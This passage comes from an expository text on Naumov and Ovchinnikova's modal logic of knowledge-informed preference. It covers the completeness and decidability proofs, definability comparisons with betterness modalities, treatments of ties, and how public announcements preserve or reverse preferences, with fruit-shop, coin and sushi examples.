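The transitivity of ≻ is much less obvious, and Naumov and Ovchinnikova say they did not expect it. Suppose w ranks above u because of φ₁ ▷ ψ₁, and u ranks above v because of φ₂ ▷ ψ₂. To rank w above v, we need a single preference that applies to both w and v, but ψ₁ and φ₂ may be different statements, so the two preferences don't necessarily form a chain.

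The fruit shop example illustrates the solution. Once Alex knows that apples are on sale and cantaloupes are not, he prefers buying apples to paying a regular price, which puts srra above srrb. He also prefers buying bananas to buying a cantaloupe, which puts srrb above srrc. Paying a regular price is not the same as buying bananas, but in srrb he does both. By monotonicity, he prefers buying apples to buying bananas at the regular price, and prefers that to buying a cantaloupe. These two preferences form a chain, so he prefers buying apples to buying a cantaloupe, which puts srra above srrc.

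The general proof works the same way. The middle world u contains both ψ₁ and φ₂, so it contains ψ₁ ∧ φ₂. Monotonicity gives φ₁ ▷ (ψ₁ ∧ φ₂) and (ψ₁ ∧ φ₂) ▷ ψ₂, and by introspection u contains both preferences. Since ψ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true in u, even the weaker form of the transitivity axiom gives φ₁ ▷ ψ₂ there. By introspection again, w contains this preference too, so w ≻ v.

### Finding two worlds that block a preference

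It remains to show that φ ▷ ψ is true in w exactly when w contains it. If w contains φ ▷ ψ, then by introspection so does every other world in its cell. By the definition of ≻, every world containing φ in that cell then ranks above every world containing ψ, so φ ▷ ψ is true in w.

Now suppose w does not contain φ ▷ ψ. We need a blocking pair in the cell of w, that is, a world u that contains φ and a world u′ that contains ψ, such that u does not rank above u′. When w does not contain Kφ, we only need to find one world in the cell without φ. For φ ▷ ψ we need two worlds, and we can't choose them separately, because u might rank above u′ through some other preference in w. For every preference σ ▷ τ in w, we have to make sure that σ is false in u or τ is false in u′.

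For example, just inside the store Alex does not prefer apples to bananas. If we took any apple world and any banana world, we might get ssra and ssrb, where the apple world ranks higher. His other preferences tell us which worlds to avoid:

- He prefers buying apples on sale to buying bananas. Since he has to buy bananas in the banana world, he must not buy apples on sale in the apple world.
- He prefers buying apples to buying bananas at the regular price. Since he has to buy apples in the apple world, he must not buy bananas at the regular price in the banana world.

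This leaves an apple world with apples at the regular price and a banana world with bananas on sale. One such pair is rsra and rsrb, which we used earlier to block the preference.

In this example we never had a choice. In general, we might be able to make either σ false in u or τ false in u′, and the wrong choice could leave us stuck at a later preference. Naumov and Ovchinnikova developed the *tumbled pairs* technique to avoid getting stuck. It builds two sets of statements, X and Y, which we will later extend to u and u′. The pair (X, Y) is *tumbled* if w contains no preference for a conjunction of finitely many statements from X over a conjunction of finitely many statements from Y.

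The construction has three steps:

1. Put φ into X and ψ into Y, and put everything that the agent knows in w into both. This pair is tumbled. Given what the agent knows, φ implies everything in X and ψ implies everything in Y, so if w contained a preference for a part of X over a part of Y, it would contain φ ▷ ψ by monotonicity.
2. Go through the preferences in w. For each preference σ ▷ τ, add ¬σ to X or ¬τ to Y, whichever keeps the pair tumbled. This may take infinitely many additions, but the final pair is still tumbled, because the definition concerns only finite parts.
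3. Use Lindenbaum's lemma to extend X to a world u and Y to a world u′.

Step 2 works only if at least one of the two additions always keeps the pair tumbled. Suppose neither did. Then there would be a finite part χ of X and a finite part γ of Y such that w contains both (χ ∧ ¬σ) ▷ γ and χ ▷ (γ ∧ ¬τ). To see what follows, take any χ-world and any γ-world in a cell where these preferences and σ ▷ τ hold:

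- If σ is false in the χ-world, it ranks above the γ-world because of (χ ∧ ¬σ) ▷ γ.
- If τ is false in the γ-world, the χ-world ranks above it because of χ ▷ (γ ∧ ¬τ).
- If σ is true in the χ-world and τ is true in the γ-world, the χ-world ranks higher because of σ ▷ τ.

So the agent prefers χ to γ, which contradicts the assumption that (X, Y) was tumbled. Since we can't yet assume that statements are true exactly in the worlds that contain them, the actual proof has to derive χ ▷ γ from the axioms, using only monotonicity and disjunction. By monotonicity, w contains both (χ ∧ ¬σ) ▷ (γ ∧ τ) and σ ▷ (γ ∧ τ), and left disjunction combines them into χ ▷ (γ ∧ τ). We already have χ ▷ (γ ∧ ¬τ), so right disjunction gives χ ▷ γ.

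Step 3 requires X and Y to be consistent, which the falsehood axioms guarantee. If X were inconsistent, some finite part of it would imply ⊥. Since the agent prefers ⊥ to everything, it would prefer this part of X to any part of Y, and the pair would not be tumbled. The same argument works for Y, because the agent prefers everything to ⊥.

The worlds u and u′ are in the cell of w because they contain everything the agent knows in w. If u ranked above u′, then u would contain a preference σ ▷ τ, with σ in u and τ in u′, and by introspection w would contain σ ▷ τ too. But step 2 put ¬σ into u or ¬τ into u′. So u does not rank above u′, and φ ▷ ψ is false in w, as we wanted.

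Strong completeness now follows. If a statement cannot be derived from some premises, the premises are consistent with its negation. Some world of the canonical model then contains the premises and the negation, so in that world the premises are true and the statement is false.

Jiang and Naumov found a similar pair differently in their logic of liking. If someone likes two kinds of people, one kind always includes the other, so we can list all the kinds she likes from narrowest to broadest. To show that she doesn't like philosophers, we need a philosopher whom she does not rank above some non-philosopher. Jiang and Naumov exclude the philosopher from as many of the narrowest kinds as consistency allows and put the non-philosopher in all the rest. Every kind she likes that includes the philosopher then also includes the non-philosopher. Preferences under ▷ relate pairs of statements and need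 not form a single list, so this method does not apply directly here.

### Testing whether a statement is a law

With a complete system, we can confirm that a statement is a law by finding a proof. But if we haven't found one, the statement may still be a law. A logic is *decidable* if some procedure determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement is a law. Naumov and Ovchinnikova do not address whether their logic is decidable, and the canonical model doesn't settle the question because it is infinite.

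For a single agent, a short argument shows that the logic is decidable. Suppose a statement θ is true in some world w. We can discard most of the model and keep only the following worlds:

- w itself
- a blocking pair from the cell of w for each preference φ ▷ ψ that occurs in θ and is false in w
- a world from the cell of w where φ is false, for each statement Kφ that occurs in θ and is false in w.

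Every part of θ keeps its truth value in the remaining worlds, because removing worlds can't make a true preference or knowledge claim false, and the false ones still have their counterexamples. If K and ▷ occur n times in total in θ, we keep at most 2n + 1 worlds. For example, "Alex does not prefer apples to bananas" needs at most three of the 12 worlds in his cell just inside the store.

We can therefore find out whether a statement is a law by checking whether its negation is true anywhere in a finite number of models of limited size. This limit also tells us that, for one agent, deciding whether a statement can be true is *NP-complete*, as in ordinary propositional logic. Roughly, this means that we can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

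With several agents, θ may be about what one agent knows about another's preferences. The worlds we keep for one agent then need their own counterexamples for the others. We can add these as fresh copies, one level at a time, and stop after as many levels as θ nests K and ▷. The model is still finite, and we can compute a bound on its size from θ, so the logic remains decidable. But the model may be exponentially larger than θ, and this argument doesn't establish the exact complexity.

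The closest later results concern related logics. Jiang and Naumov prove that their logic of liking is decidable by building a finite version of the canonical model from only the statements relevant to the one being tested. In the 2024 journal version of their paper on happiness, Azimipour and Naumov give a sound and complete system for happiness and sadness and show that neither can be defined in terms of the other.

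Naumov and Ovchinnikova's work does not yet include a complete system for groups. They allow any number of agents, but each axiom is about one agent, and the language cannot express what a group prefers. We could pool the members' information, so that the group's cell contains only the worlds that no member can tell apart from the actual one. We could then rank one world above another for the group only if every member does. The pooled relation is still an equivalence relation and the shared ranking is still a strict partial order, so the group would obey all twelve laws.

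If every member prefers φ to ψ, the group would prefer φ to ψ too, because the group's cell lies inside each member's cell. A complete system would need this law and perhaps others that connect the group to its members. The system would also depend on how we combine the members' rankings. Majority voting, for example, can put w above u, u above v and v above w, which makes the group's ranking intransitive.

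## What the language of known preference can and cannot say

Kφ is equivalent to (¬φ) ▷ (¬φ), so we could remove K from the language. Knowledge is therefore *definable* from preference. In general, a modality is definable from others if every statement that uses it can be replaced by one that uses only the others and is true in exactly the same worlds of every model.

We can show that a modality is definable by giving a translation. To prove that it isn't definable, we have to rule out infinitely many possible translations at once. It is enough to find two worlds, perhaps in different models, that agree on every statement of the language but disagree on the statement we want to translate. Any translation would have the same truth value in both worlds, so it would be wrong in one of them.

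We can use this method to compare the language with K and ▷ to the language with K and two betterness modalities, [≻] and [≻]'. The modality [≻] ranges over all worlds better than the current one, while [≻]' ranges over only those in the same cell.

### What betterness leaves out

Suppose the traveller knows neither where she will spend the day nor what the weather will be, so that all four worlds are in one cell. The language has a single variable, p, for "she is at the coast". Here are two ways she might rank the worlds:

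| World | p | Better worlds, first model | Better worlds, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast in the sun | True | None | None |
| Coast in the rain | True | None | None |
| Museum in the sun | False | Both coast worlds | Coast in the sun |
| Museum in the rain | False | Both coast worlds | Coast in the rain |

In the first model, she ranks any day at the coast above any day in the museum, so p ▷ ¬p is true. In the second, she ranks the coast above the museum when the weather is the same, but leaves days with different weather unranked. Here p ▷ ¬p is false, because she does not rank the coast in the sun above the museum in the rain.

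Naumov and Ovchinnikova use two models with this structure to prove that ▷ is not definable from K, [≻] and [≻]'. We show that on every statement of that language, the four coast worlds in the two models agree with one another, and so do the four museum worlds. This is true of p. If it is true of φ, it is also true of the longer statements we can build from φ:

- Kφ is true if φ is true at the coast and in the museum. Each model has worlds of both kinds, so Kφ has the same truth value in all eight worlds.
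- [≻]φ is vacuously true in every coast world, because nothing is better. In a museum world, there is at least one better world and all the better worlds are coast worlds. Since φ has the same truth value in all of those, it doesn't matter whether there are one or two.
- [≻]'φ is equivalent to [≻]φ here, because each model has only one cell.

If the language had a variable for sunny weather, we could tell these two models apart, because in the museum in the sun, [≻]"it is sunny" would be true in the second model and false in the first. But a definition of ▷ has to work in every model, including those where no variable describes the difference between the worlds.

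The proof adapts one by van Benthem, van Otterloo and Roy (2005) in *Preference logic, conditionals and solution concepts in games*. They compare a model with one p-world and one q-world to a model with two copies of this pair and no ranking between the copies. They also give an example of what betterness can express. Someone who prefers a raise to honours may mean that for every situation with honours there is a better one with a raise. This is the every–some rule, and inside a cell we can write it as K(ψ → ¬[≻]'¬φ), where ψ is "she gets honours" and φ is "she gets a raise". She may instead mean that every situation with a raise is better than every one with honours, which betterness cannot express.

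A modality for *worse* worlds would not help, since in both of the traveller's models the coast worlds have only museum worlds below them and the museum worlds have none. We would need a modality for the worlds in the cell that are not ranked below the current world. Then φ ▷ ψ would mean that the agent knows that if φ is true, ψ is false in all those worlds. In their paper on ceteris paribus preferences, van Benthem and colleagues decline to add "ad-hoc modalities" for this purpose and instead assume that the agent can compare any two worlds.

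### Rankings without gaps

A strict ranking is *total* if, of any two different worlds, one always ranks above the other. For total rankings, Naumov and Ovchinnikova prove that ▷ is definable:

φ ▷ ψ if and only if K(φ → (¬ψ ∧ [≻]'¬ψ)).

The right-hand side means that, in the cell, no φ-world is also a ψ-world and no ψ-world is better than any φ-world. If the agent prefers φ to ψ, both conditions hold for any strict ranking. For the other direction, take a φ-world u and a ψ-world v in the cell. They are different worlds because ψ is false in u. Since v is not better than u, u must be better than v if the ranking is total. This last step fails if u and v are unranked relative to each other.

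Alex's ranking has many unranked pairs. Let φ be "Alex buys apples and bananas are on sale" and ψ "Alex buys apples and bananas are at the regular price". Once Alex knows that apples are on sale and cantaloupes are not, φ is true in his cell only in ssra and ψ only in srra. These worlds are tied, and nothing in the cell is better than either of them. The formula is therefore true, and it stays true if we swap φ and ψ. On this reading, Alex would prefer each to the other, although he doesn't care what bananas cost when he buys apples.

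When every unranked pair is a tie, as it is for Alex, we can solve this by starting from "at least as good as". Van Benthem and colleagues show that if the agent can compare any two worlds (totality), every φ-world is better than every ψ-world exactly when no ψ-world is at least as good as any φ-world. Inside the cell, this gives the right answer about bananas, because srra is at least as good as ssra. It also excludes overlap without a separate clause, since every world is at least as good as itself. Girard (2008), in *Modal logic for belief and preference change*, notes that the proof uses totality only to get from "v is not at least as good as u" to "u is better than v". So the rule allows ties but not pairs that the agent cannot compare.

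We can't define ▷ from K and [≻]' alone, even when all unranked pairs are ties. Suppose a cell consists of an infinite sequence of p-worlds, each better than the last, and one world y where p is false. In one model y ranks below all the p-worlds, and in another it ties with the lowest of them. In both models, every world has better worlds, all of them p-worlds. By the same argument as for the traveller, no statement built from K and [≻]' distinguishes the two models, but p ▷ ¬p is true only in the first.

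### What known preference leaves out

In the other direction, neither [≻] nor [≻]' is definable from K and ▷. The two-world model used earlier to show that an agent can be ignorant of [≻]'p also proves this, because its two worlds agree on every statement built from K and ▷. The ranking in that model is total, so neither operator is definable even when rankings must be total. For total rankings, the language with K and [≻]' is therefore strictly more expressive than the language with K and ▷. For rankings in general, each language can express something that the other cannot.

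The language of known preference can still express some unknown preferences. Although an agent always knows whether φ ▷ ψ is true, it may not know whether a combination of such preferences with ordinary facts is true. Let C be "cantaloupes are on sale", φ "Alex buys apples" and ψ "Alex buys a cantaloupe", and consider:

(C → (φ ∧ C) ▷ (ψ ∧ C)) ∧ (¬C → (φ ∧ ¬C) ▷ (ψ ∧ ¬C)).

Outside the store, this is true exactly when cantaloupes are at the regular price. Alex's friend meant this by telling him that he would rather have apples today, and Alex doesn't know whether it is true. The language can express it because it has a variable for the fact it depends on.

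With enough variables, we can even translate [≻]' within a particular model. In the shop, the prices and the purchase give each world u a description d_u that fits no other world. Then [≻]'φ is equivalent to the conjunction of the following clauses, one for each ordered pair of different worlds u and v:

(d_u ∧ (d_v ▷ d_u)) → K(d_v → φ).

If u is the actual world and v is a better world in the cell, the clause requires φ to be true in v. If v is outside the cell, the clause is true automatically. There are 24 × 23 = 552 clauses. The translation fails in the two-world model because no variable separates its worlds, so there are no descriptions to use.

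Some preferences that an agent knows it has are also beyond this language. Suppose a traveller's cell contains just three worlds, and she ranks them in one of these two ways:

| Rank | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Coast | Museum |
| Middle | Museum | Coast |
| Worst | Coast | Museum |

Under the every–some rule, she prefers the coast in the first case but not in the second, and in both cases she knows whether she prefers it. But if p is again the only variable, no statement built from K and ▷ is true in one case and false in the other. Neither p ▷ ¬p nor ¬p ▷ p is true in either case, and any other preference we can write is either vacuous or false in both. So ▷ cannot express the every–some rule, even for total rankings.

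### Alternatives that overlap

Preferring φ to ψ under ▷ requires the agent to know that they are not both true, which rules out some natural comparisons. Suppose Alex is just inside the store, where he knows only that cantaloupes are at the regular price, and someone offers him a choice of two vouchers. One is valid for apples or bananas and the other for bananas or a cantaloupe. Let φ be "Alex buys apples or bananas" and ψ be "Alex buys bananas or a cantaloupe". He does not prefer φ to ψ under ▷, because both are true if he buys bananas.

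Halldén's comparison inside the cell, written φ ▶ ψ, leaves out the worlds where both φ and ψ are true. In Alex's case, φ is "Alex buys apples" and ψ is "Alex buys a cantaloupe". All the apple worlds in his cell rank higher than the cantaloupe worlds, so φ ▶ ψ is true.

Ignoring the worlds where both statements are true often matches how people talk. Girard recalls that the philosopher Castañeda took St Paul's "better to marry than to burn" to mean that marrying and not burning is better than burning and not marrying. But the ignored worlds can matter. In an example from Naumov and Ovchinnikova, Alex and Brittany each choose between the opera and football, and Brittany doesn't know which Alex has chosen. She would rather they both went to the opera than both to football, and she doesn't rank an evening apart above both going to football. Under ▶, she prefers "at least one of us goes to the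 opera" to "at least one of us goes to football", because the comparison ignores the evenings apart, when both statements are true.

Leaving out the overlap also creates more vacuous preferences. A preference with ▷ is vacuous only if the agent knows that one of the statements is false, but a preference with ▶ is vacuous whenever the agent knows that one statement implies the other. Outside the store, Alex vacuously prefers "Alex buys apples" to "Alex buys fruit", because there is no world where he buys apples but not fruit. He also vacuously prefers "Alex buys fruit" to "Alex buys bananas". But he doesn't prefer apples to bananas, so ▶ is not transitive, even though the middle statement is true in every world. The condition that makes transitivity valid for ▷ is not enough for ▶.

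We don't have to choose between the two modalities, because Naumov and Ovchinnikova show that each is definable from the other:

- φ ▶ ψ is equivalent to (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ▷ (ψ ∧ ¬φ).
- φ ▷ ψ is equivalent to K¬(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ (φ ▶ ψ).
- Kφ is equivalent to (φ ▶ ¬φ) ∧ (¬φ ▶ φ) ∧ φ.

The last equivalence lets us remove K from the one before it. It holds because the first two conditions can both be true only if φ has the same truth value throughout the cell, and the third condition makes that value "true". The two languages can therefore express exactly the same things, so ▶ cannot express anything that ▷ cannot.

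### Four ways to allow ties

Under ▷, an agent can only prefer one statement to another strictly. Naumov and Ovchinnikova describe four ways to relax this.

One option is to let worlds rank above themselves, so that ≻ only has to be transitive. Two worlds can then each rank above the other, which we can read as a tie. The strictness axiom is no longer valid. But the completeness proof uses it only to show that no world ranks above itself, so the other eleven axioms are sound and complete for these models.

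Naumov and Ovchinnikova suspect that knowledge is no longer definable from preference in this setting, but they did not try to prove it. A short proof uses two models. The first has a single world, where p is true. The second has two worlds in one cell, w, where p is true, and v, where p is false. In both models, every world ranks above every world, including itself, so every statement of the form φ ▷ ψ is true everywhere. The single world and w therefore agree on all statements that don't use K, but Kp is true in the single world and false in w.

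Ties in the ordinary sense also require every world to be at least as good as itself. The same eleven axioms are complete for these rankings. To show this, we make two copies of each world in the canonical model, and let one copy be at least as good as another if the canonical ranking puts the first copy's original above the second's, or if they are the same copy. Whenever two worlds block a preference in the canonical model, we can choose different copies of them to block it in the new model.

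A second option is to read the ranking as "at least as good as" but rule out ties between different worlds. A third option, which gives the same logic, keeps the ranking strict but changes the definition of φ ▷ ψ so that each φ-world must be better than or identical to each ψ-world. Under both options, Alex cannot treat ssra and srra as tied, and an agent can prefer φ to ψ only if φ and ψ are both true in at most one world of the cell.

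Naumov and Ovchinnikova could not find a completeness proof for these two options. The eleven axioms are not enough, because there is a further law:

φ ▷ φ → (K(φ → χ) ∨ K(φ → ¬χ)).

If φ ▷ φ is true, the cell contains at most one φ-world, so χ is either true in all the φ-worlds or false in all of them. We can't derive this from the eleven axioms, since it fails when two φ-worlds that differ on χ tie with each other and each ranks above itself. Under these two options, we can still define knowledge by replacing ▶ with ▷ in the formula that defines it for ▶.

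The fourth option leaves the models and ▷ unchanged and adds a new modality, ⊵:

φ ⊵ ψ means K(φ ↔ ψ) ∨ (φ ▷ ψ).

Here ↔ means "if and only if", so φ ⊵ ψ is true if the agent prefers φ to ψ or knows that they have the same truth value. Naumov and Ovchinnikova make two claims about ⊵ that need correcting.

They claim that Kφ is equivalent to φ ⊵ ⊤, where ⊤ is true in every world. But φ ⊵ ⊤ is also true when the agent knows that φ is *false*, because φ ▷ ⊤ is then vacuously true. Just inside the store, Alex knows that cantaloupes are not on sale. If φ is "cantaloupes are on sale", φ ⊵ ⊤ is true and Kφ is false. So φ ⊵ ⊤ means that the agent knows *whether* φ is true, and we get knowledge by adding that it is true:

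Kφ is equivalent to φ ∧ (φ ⊵ ⊤).

They also claim that φ ▷ ψ is equivalent to ¬K(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ (φ ⊵ ψ). This fails when the agent knows that both statements are false. Alex knows that he will buy neither pears nor grapes, so he vacuously prefers pears to grapes under ▷. But he also knows that "Alex buys pears" and "Alex buys grapes" have the same truth value, which makes the proposed translation false. We can repair it by requiring the agent to know that the statements are not both true:

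φ ▷ ψ is equivalent to K¬(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ (φ ⊵ ψ).

If φ ⊵ ψ is true because the agent prefers φ to ψ, there is nothing more to show. If it is true because the agent knows that φ and ψ have the same truth value, then the agent also knows that both are false, so φ ▷ ψ is vacuously true. With both repairs, ▷ and ⊵ can be defined from each other, and the completeness theorem carries over as Naumov and Ovchinnikova intended.

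⊵ does not express ties in the ranking. When Alex is buying apples, a sale on bananas makes no difference to him, but "Alex buys apples and bananas are on sale" ⊵ "Alex buys apples and bananas are at the regular price" is false, because he neither prefers the first nor knows that the two have the same truth value. No other statement built from K and ▷ can express that ssra and srra are tied, because a strict ranking does not distinguish ties from incomparable pairs.

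## How learning creates, preserves and reverses a preference

When Alex reads a price tag, his ranking stays the same but his information cell shrinks, which alone can give him a new preference. Lang and van der Torre, in *From belief change to preference change*, distinguish four ways preferences might change: the agent learns a new fact, the world changes, the agent itself changes, or the preferences change by themselves. Alex's case is the first kind. Spohn explains such changes by noting that we prefer means because of our aims, and we can learn that other means would serve those aims better. Alex's ranking represents his aims, and the three fruits are the means.

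A preference can also change without learning, because the ranking itself changes. Liu describes someone who is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" If she accepts the suggestion, she now ranks the trip above staying at home, although she has learned nothing about it. From here on, the ranking stays fixed and only the agent's information changes.

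### Learning as the removal of worlds

To model learning, we remove the worlds that the news rules out. Logicians call this a *public announcement*, because if there are several agents, they all hear the news together. We write [χ]φ for "after the agents learn χ, φ is true". (The brackets now contain a piece of news, not a list of matters to hold fixed.) The truth condition is:

[χ]φ is true in w if and only if χ is false in w, or φ is true in w after we remove every world where χ is false.

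Agents can learn χ only in worlds where it is true. In worlds where χ is false, [χ]φ counts as true by default.

Naumov and Ovchinnikova suggest adding this modality to their language. The news removes some worlds and leaves the ranking and the relation ~ unchanged among the rest. As Liu notes, removing worlds preserves properties such as transitivity, because whatever holds for all worlds also holds for any selection of them. The result is therefore still a model of the right kind, and the twelve axioms still hold after the news.

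### Why a preference survives the news

A factual statement says nothing about anyone's knowledge or preferences, so it stays true in the same worlds when we remove others. If φ and ψ are factual, the following law holds for any news χ:

φ ▷ ψ → [χ](φ ▷ ψ).

We can call this law *persistence*. To prove it, suppose the agent prefers φ to ψ and then learns χ. Learning χ can only remove worlds from the agent's cell. Every φ-world in the old cell ranked above every ψ-world in it, so every φ-world that remains still ranks above every ψ-world that remains.

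For example, when Alex has just entered the store, his preference for apples over cantaloupes depends on comparing 16 pairs of worlds. When he learns that apples are on sale, only four of these pairs remain, and the apple world still ranks higher in each.

The *lack* of a preference may not persist, because learning can remove every pair that blocks the preference. Just inside the store, only the pairs with regular-price apples and sale bananas stop Alex from preferring apples to bananas. If he learns that apples are on sale, or that bananas are at the regular price, all these pairs disappear and he prefers apples. If he learns instead that apples are at the regular price and bananas are on sale, he prefers bananas.

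Once an agent has one of these preferences, no further news about the facts can truly reverse it. Suppose the agent prefers φ to ψ, both factual, and after some news prefers ψ to φ. By persistence, it still prefers φ to ψ. As we saw, these opposite preferences can hold together only vacuously, so the news must have ruled out one of the options.

Introspection gave us no reason to choose ▷ over the every–some rule, but the two rules differ on persistence. Applied inside the cell, the every–some rule already makes Alex prefer apples to bananas when he is just inside the store. If he then learns that apples are at the regular price and bananas are on sale, the rule makes him prefer bananas. This is a real reversal because both options are still possible.

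We can state the relation between the two rules exactly if we treat any set of worlds in the cell as something the agent might learn. Suppose that the agent prefers φ to ψ under the every–some rule, and would still do so after any news that left both options possible. Take any φ-world u and any ψ-world u′ in its cell. News might rule out every world except these two, and the preference would then survive only if u ≻ u′. By assumption it does survive, so u ≻ u′ for every such pair, and φ ▷ ψ is true. Conversely, if φ ▷ ψ is true, the every–some preference survives any news that leaves both options possible.

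So when both options are possible, a knowledge-informed preference is an every–some preference that no new information could overturn unless it ruled out one of the options. This is useful when information is hard to get. Once Alex knows that apples are on sale, he can stop looking for the price of bananas, at least if he is only choosing between apples and bananas.

### Working out a preference before the news arrives

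We can find out what an agent would prefer after some news without actually removing any worlds:

[χ](φ ▷ ψ) ↔ (χ → (χ ∧ [χ]φ) ▷ (χ ∧ [χ]ψ)).

Logicians call such a law a *reduction law*, because it reduces a claim about the situation after the news to a claim about the situation before it. We can derive it from the definitions of [χ] and ▷:

1. If χ is false in w, both sides are true in w.
2. If χ is true in w, the agent's cell after the news consists of the worlds in its old cell where χ is true.
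3. In each of these worlds, φ is true after the news exactly when χ ∧ [χ]φ was true before it, and likewise for ψ.
4. The agent therefore prefers φ to ψ after the news exactly when it already ranks every world in its old cell where χ ∧ [χ]φ is true above every world there where χ ∧ [χ]ψ is true.

The right-hand side must include χ as well as [χ]φ, because [χ]φ is also true wherever χ is false, and learning χ removes those worlds.

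For factual φ, χ ∧ [χ]φ is equivalent to χ ∧ φ. So when φ and ψ are factual and χ is true, the agent will prefer φ to ψ after learning χ exactly when it already prefers χ ∧ φ to χ ∧ ψ. This gives a second proof of persistence, since by monotonicity an agent that prefers φ to ψ also prefers χ ∧ φ to χ ∧ ψ.

Just inside the store, Alex ranks ssra and srra above ssrb and srrb, so he already prefers "apples are on sale and Alex buys apples" to "apples are on sale and Alex buys bananas". By introspection he knows that he has this preference, so before he reads the tag, he can tell that a sale on apples would make him prefer apples.

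We can now restate the friend's claim that Alex would rather have apples than a cantaloupe today. With C for "cantaloupes are on sale", φ for "Alex buys apples" and ψ for "Alex buys a cantaloupe", it becomes:

[C](φ ▷ ψ) ∧ [¬C](φ ▷ ψ).

Alex will prefer apples once he learns whether cantaloupes are on sale. The reduction law turns this into the formula we used earlier for his unknown preference. Reading the price tag therefore gives Alex a knowledge-informed preference that he lacked and lets him discover a fact-dependent preference that he already had.

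An agent can even know that it will have a certain preference whatever it learns, and still not have that preference yet. Alex is in this position with apples and bananas if the sign outside says they always go on sale together.

Similar laws cover the rest of the language:

- [χ]p ↔ (χ → p), for any variable p
- [χ]¬φ ↔ (χ → ¬[χ]φ)
- [χ](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([χ]φ ∧ [χ]ψ)
- [χ]Kφ ↔ (χ → K[χ]φ), which Liu gives in an equivalent form

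With these laws, we can push [χ] inwards until it applies only to variables, and then eliminate it. If one announcement contains another, we start with the innermost. Every statement about what an agent will know or prefer after some news therefore has a translation that uses only K and ▷. So if we add these laws to the twelve axioms, along with a rule that lets us replace statements with provably equivalent ones, the system is still complete and decidable, though the translation may be much longer than the original.

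### The coin and the apocalypse

Persistence requires φ and ψ to be factual. Naumov and Ovchinnikova give an example in which they are not, and in which news does reverse a preference. An agent has tossed a coin and hasn't seen the result. It doesn't care how the coin landed, but it fears that the world will end tomorrow and would prefer that it didn't. There are four worlds, which the agent cannot tell apart: heads or tails, with or without an apocalypse. The two statements are:

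- φ: the agent knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the apocalypse is tomorrow.
- ψ: the agent knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the apocalypse is *not* tomorrow.

In fact the coin landed heads, and the agent then learns this. Exactly one of φ and ψ is true in each world:

| World | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, apocalypse | ψ | φ |
| Heads, no apocalypse | φ | ψ |
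| Tails, apocalypse | ψ | (removed) |
| Tails, no apocalypse | φ | (removed) |

Before the news, the agent doesn't know that the coin landed heads, so φ is true exactly where there is no apocalypse. The agent therefore prefers φ to ψ. Once it learns that the coin landed heads, φ is true exactly where there is an apocalypse, so it prefers ψ to φ. Neither preference is vacuous, because φ and ψ are both possible before and after the news.

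The ranking hasn't changed, and the agent has wanted to avoid the apocalypse all along. But the world with heads and no apocalypse made φ true before the news and makes ψ true after it, so only the statements that describe the outcomes have swapped. A simpler example is "the coin landed heads and the agent doesn't know it", which can be true until someone tells the agent how the coin landed, and is then false.

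Not every statement about knowledge causes this problem. The proof of persistence only requires that the news not make φ or ψ true in any world where it was false before. "The agent doesn't know that the coin landed heads" meets this condition, because if the agent doesn't know it after the news, it didn't know it before. "The agent knows that the coin landed heads" fails the condition, and the preference can be lost. Before the news, the agent knows that this statement is false, so the agent vacuously prefers it to "there is no apocalypse tomorrow". After the news, both statements are true in the world with heads and no apocalypse, so the agent no longer has this preference.

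### The old fish

A more ordinary example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Lang and van der Torre, also seems to contradict persistence. Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, then learns that the fish is old and wants not to eat it. She has learned only a fact, and she could still eat the sushi or leave it, yet her preference seems to have reversed.

Suppose she ranks eating fresh sushi highest, eating old sushi lowest, and leaving the plate alone in between, whether the fish is fresh or old. The fish is in fact old, so she can't know at first that it is fresh. Her cell therefore contains a world where she eats old fish, and this world ranks below those where she leaves the plate alone. So under ▷ she does not at first prefer eating the sushi. When she learns that the fish is old, she comes to prefer leaving it, which is a new preference and not the reversal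 of an earlier one.

By the same reasoning, if true news about the facts makes someone switch her preference from one option to another, and both are still possible after the news, she cannot have had a knowledge-informed preference for the first option.

We could defend the definition by saying that she spoke loosely. If a friend had asked "Even if the fish is old?", she would probably have said "Of course not", and this would have sounded like a clarification, not a change of mind. On this view, she preferred eating the sushi *and the fish being fresh* to leaving the plate alone. She has this preference under ▷ from the start, and she keeps it after the news, though only vacuously.

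But she also wouldn't want the sushi if someone had poisoned it, or if it belonged to the person at the next table. As with the wine drinker and the iron bar, the list of such conditions has no obvious end. If she has to rule out everything on it before she can prefer the sushi, then almost nobody prefers one lunch to another.

The other response is that she did want the sushi, and that the definition misses *defeasible* preferences, which an agent has for now but would give up if it learned something unexpected. Ordinary speech supports this, since "I wouldn't have wanted it if I had known" implies that she did want it. Her wanting it also explains why she picked up her chopsticks. Lang and van der Torre accept such preferences and adopt a weaker principle than persistence. As the encyclopedia explains it, the principle is that learning something the agent expected should not change its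 preferences, though unexpected news can.

Under the every–some rule, she prefers eating the sushi at first, because eating fresh fish ranks above leaving the plate alone, and the news reverses this preference. That seems correct, but under the rule she would still prefer eating the sushi at first if the waiter had warned her that the fish was probably old, because a single world with fresh fish is enough. To explain why the warning matters, we would have to compare only the plausible worlds in her cell.

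The second response is closer to what people mean by "want". Knowledge-informed preference concerns only whether her information had already settled the matter, which it had not.

### Settling for silver

Naumov and Ovchinnikova think their definition models *adaptive preferences* well, which they describe as preferences that change with the information available to the agent. They cite Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). In their example, an athlete learns that he won't get a gold medal and starts to prefer a silver one.

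Suppose he might win gold, silver or nothing, and ranks them in that order. At first he doesn't prefer getting silver to not getting it, because not getting silver might mean winning gold. Once he knows he has lost the gold, not getting silver means getting nothing, so he prefers getting silver. He preferred silver to nothing all along, and by persistence he still does. The only change is that he has ruled out gold as a way of not getting silver.

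Many people use "adaptive preference" for a more worrying case, in which an agent ranks something lower because he can't have it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they were sour anyway. The athlete's ranking has not changed, and he would still take the gold if the judges corrected the result. With a fixed ranking, the model can represent an agent who makes the best of what is left, but not one who changes his standards to suit his situation.

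Liu's formula for *regret* separates the two cases. An agent regrets missing φ if it knows that φ is false, but φ is true in some better world:

K¬φ ∧ ¬[≻]¬φ.

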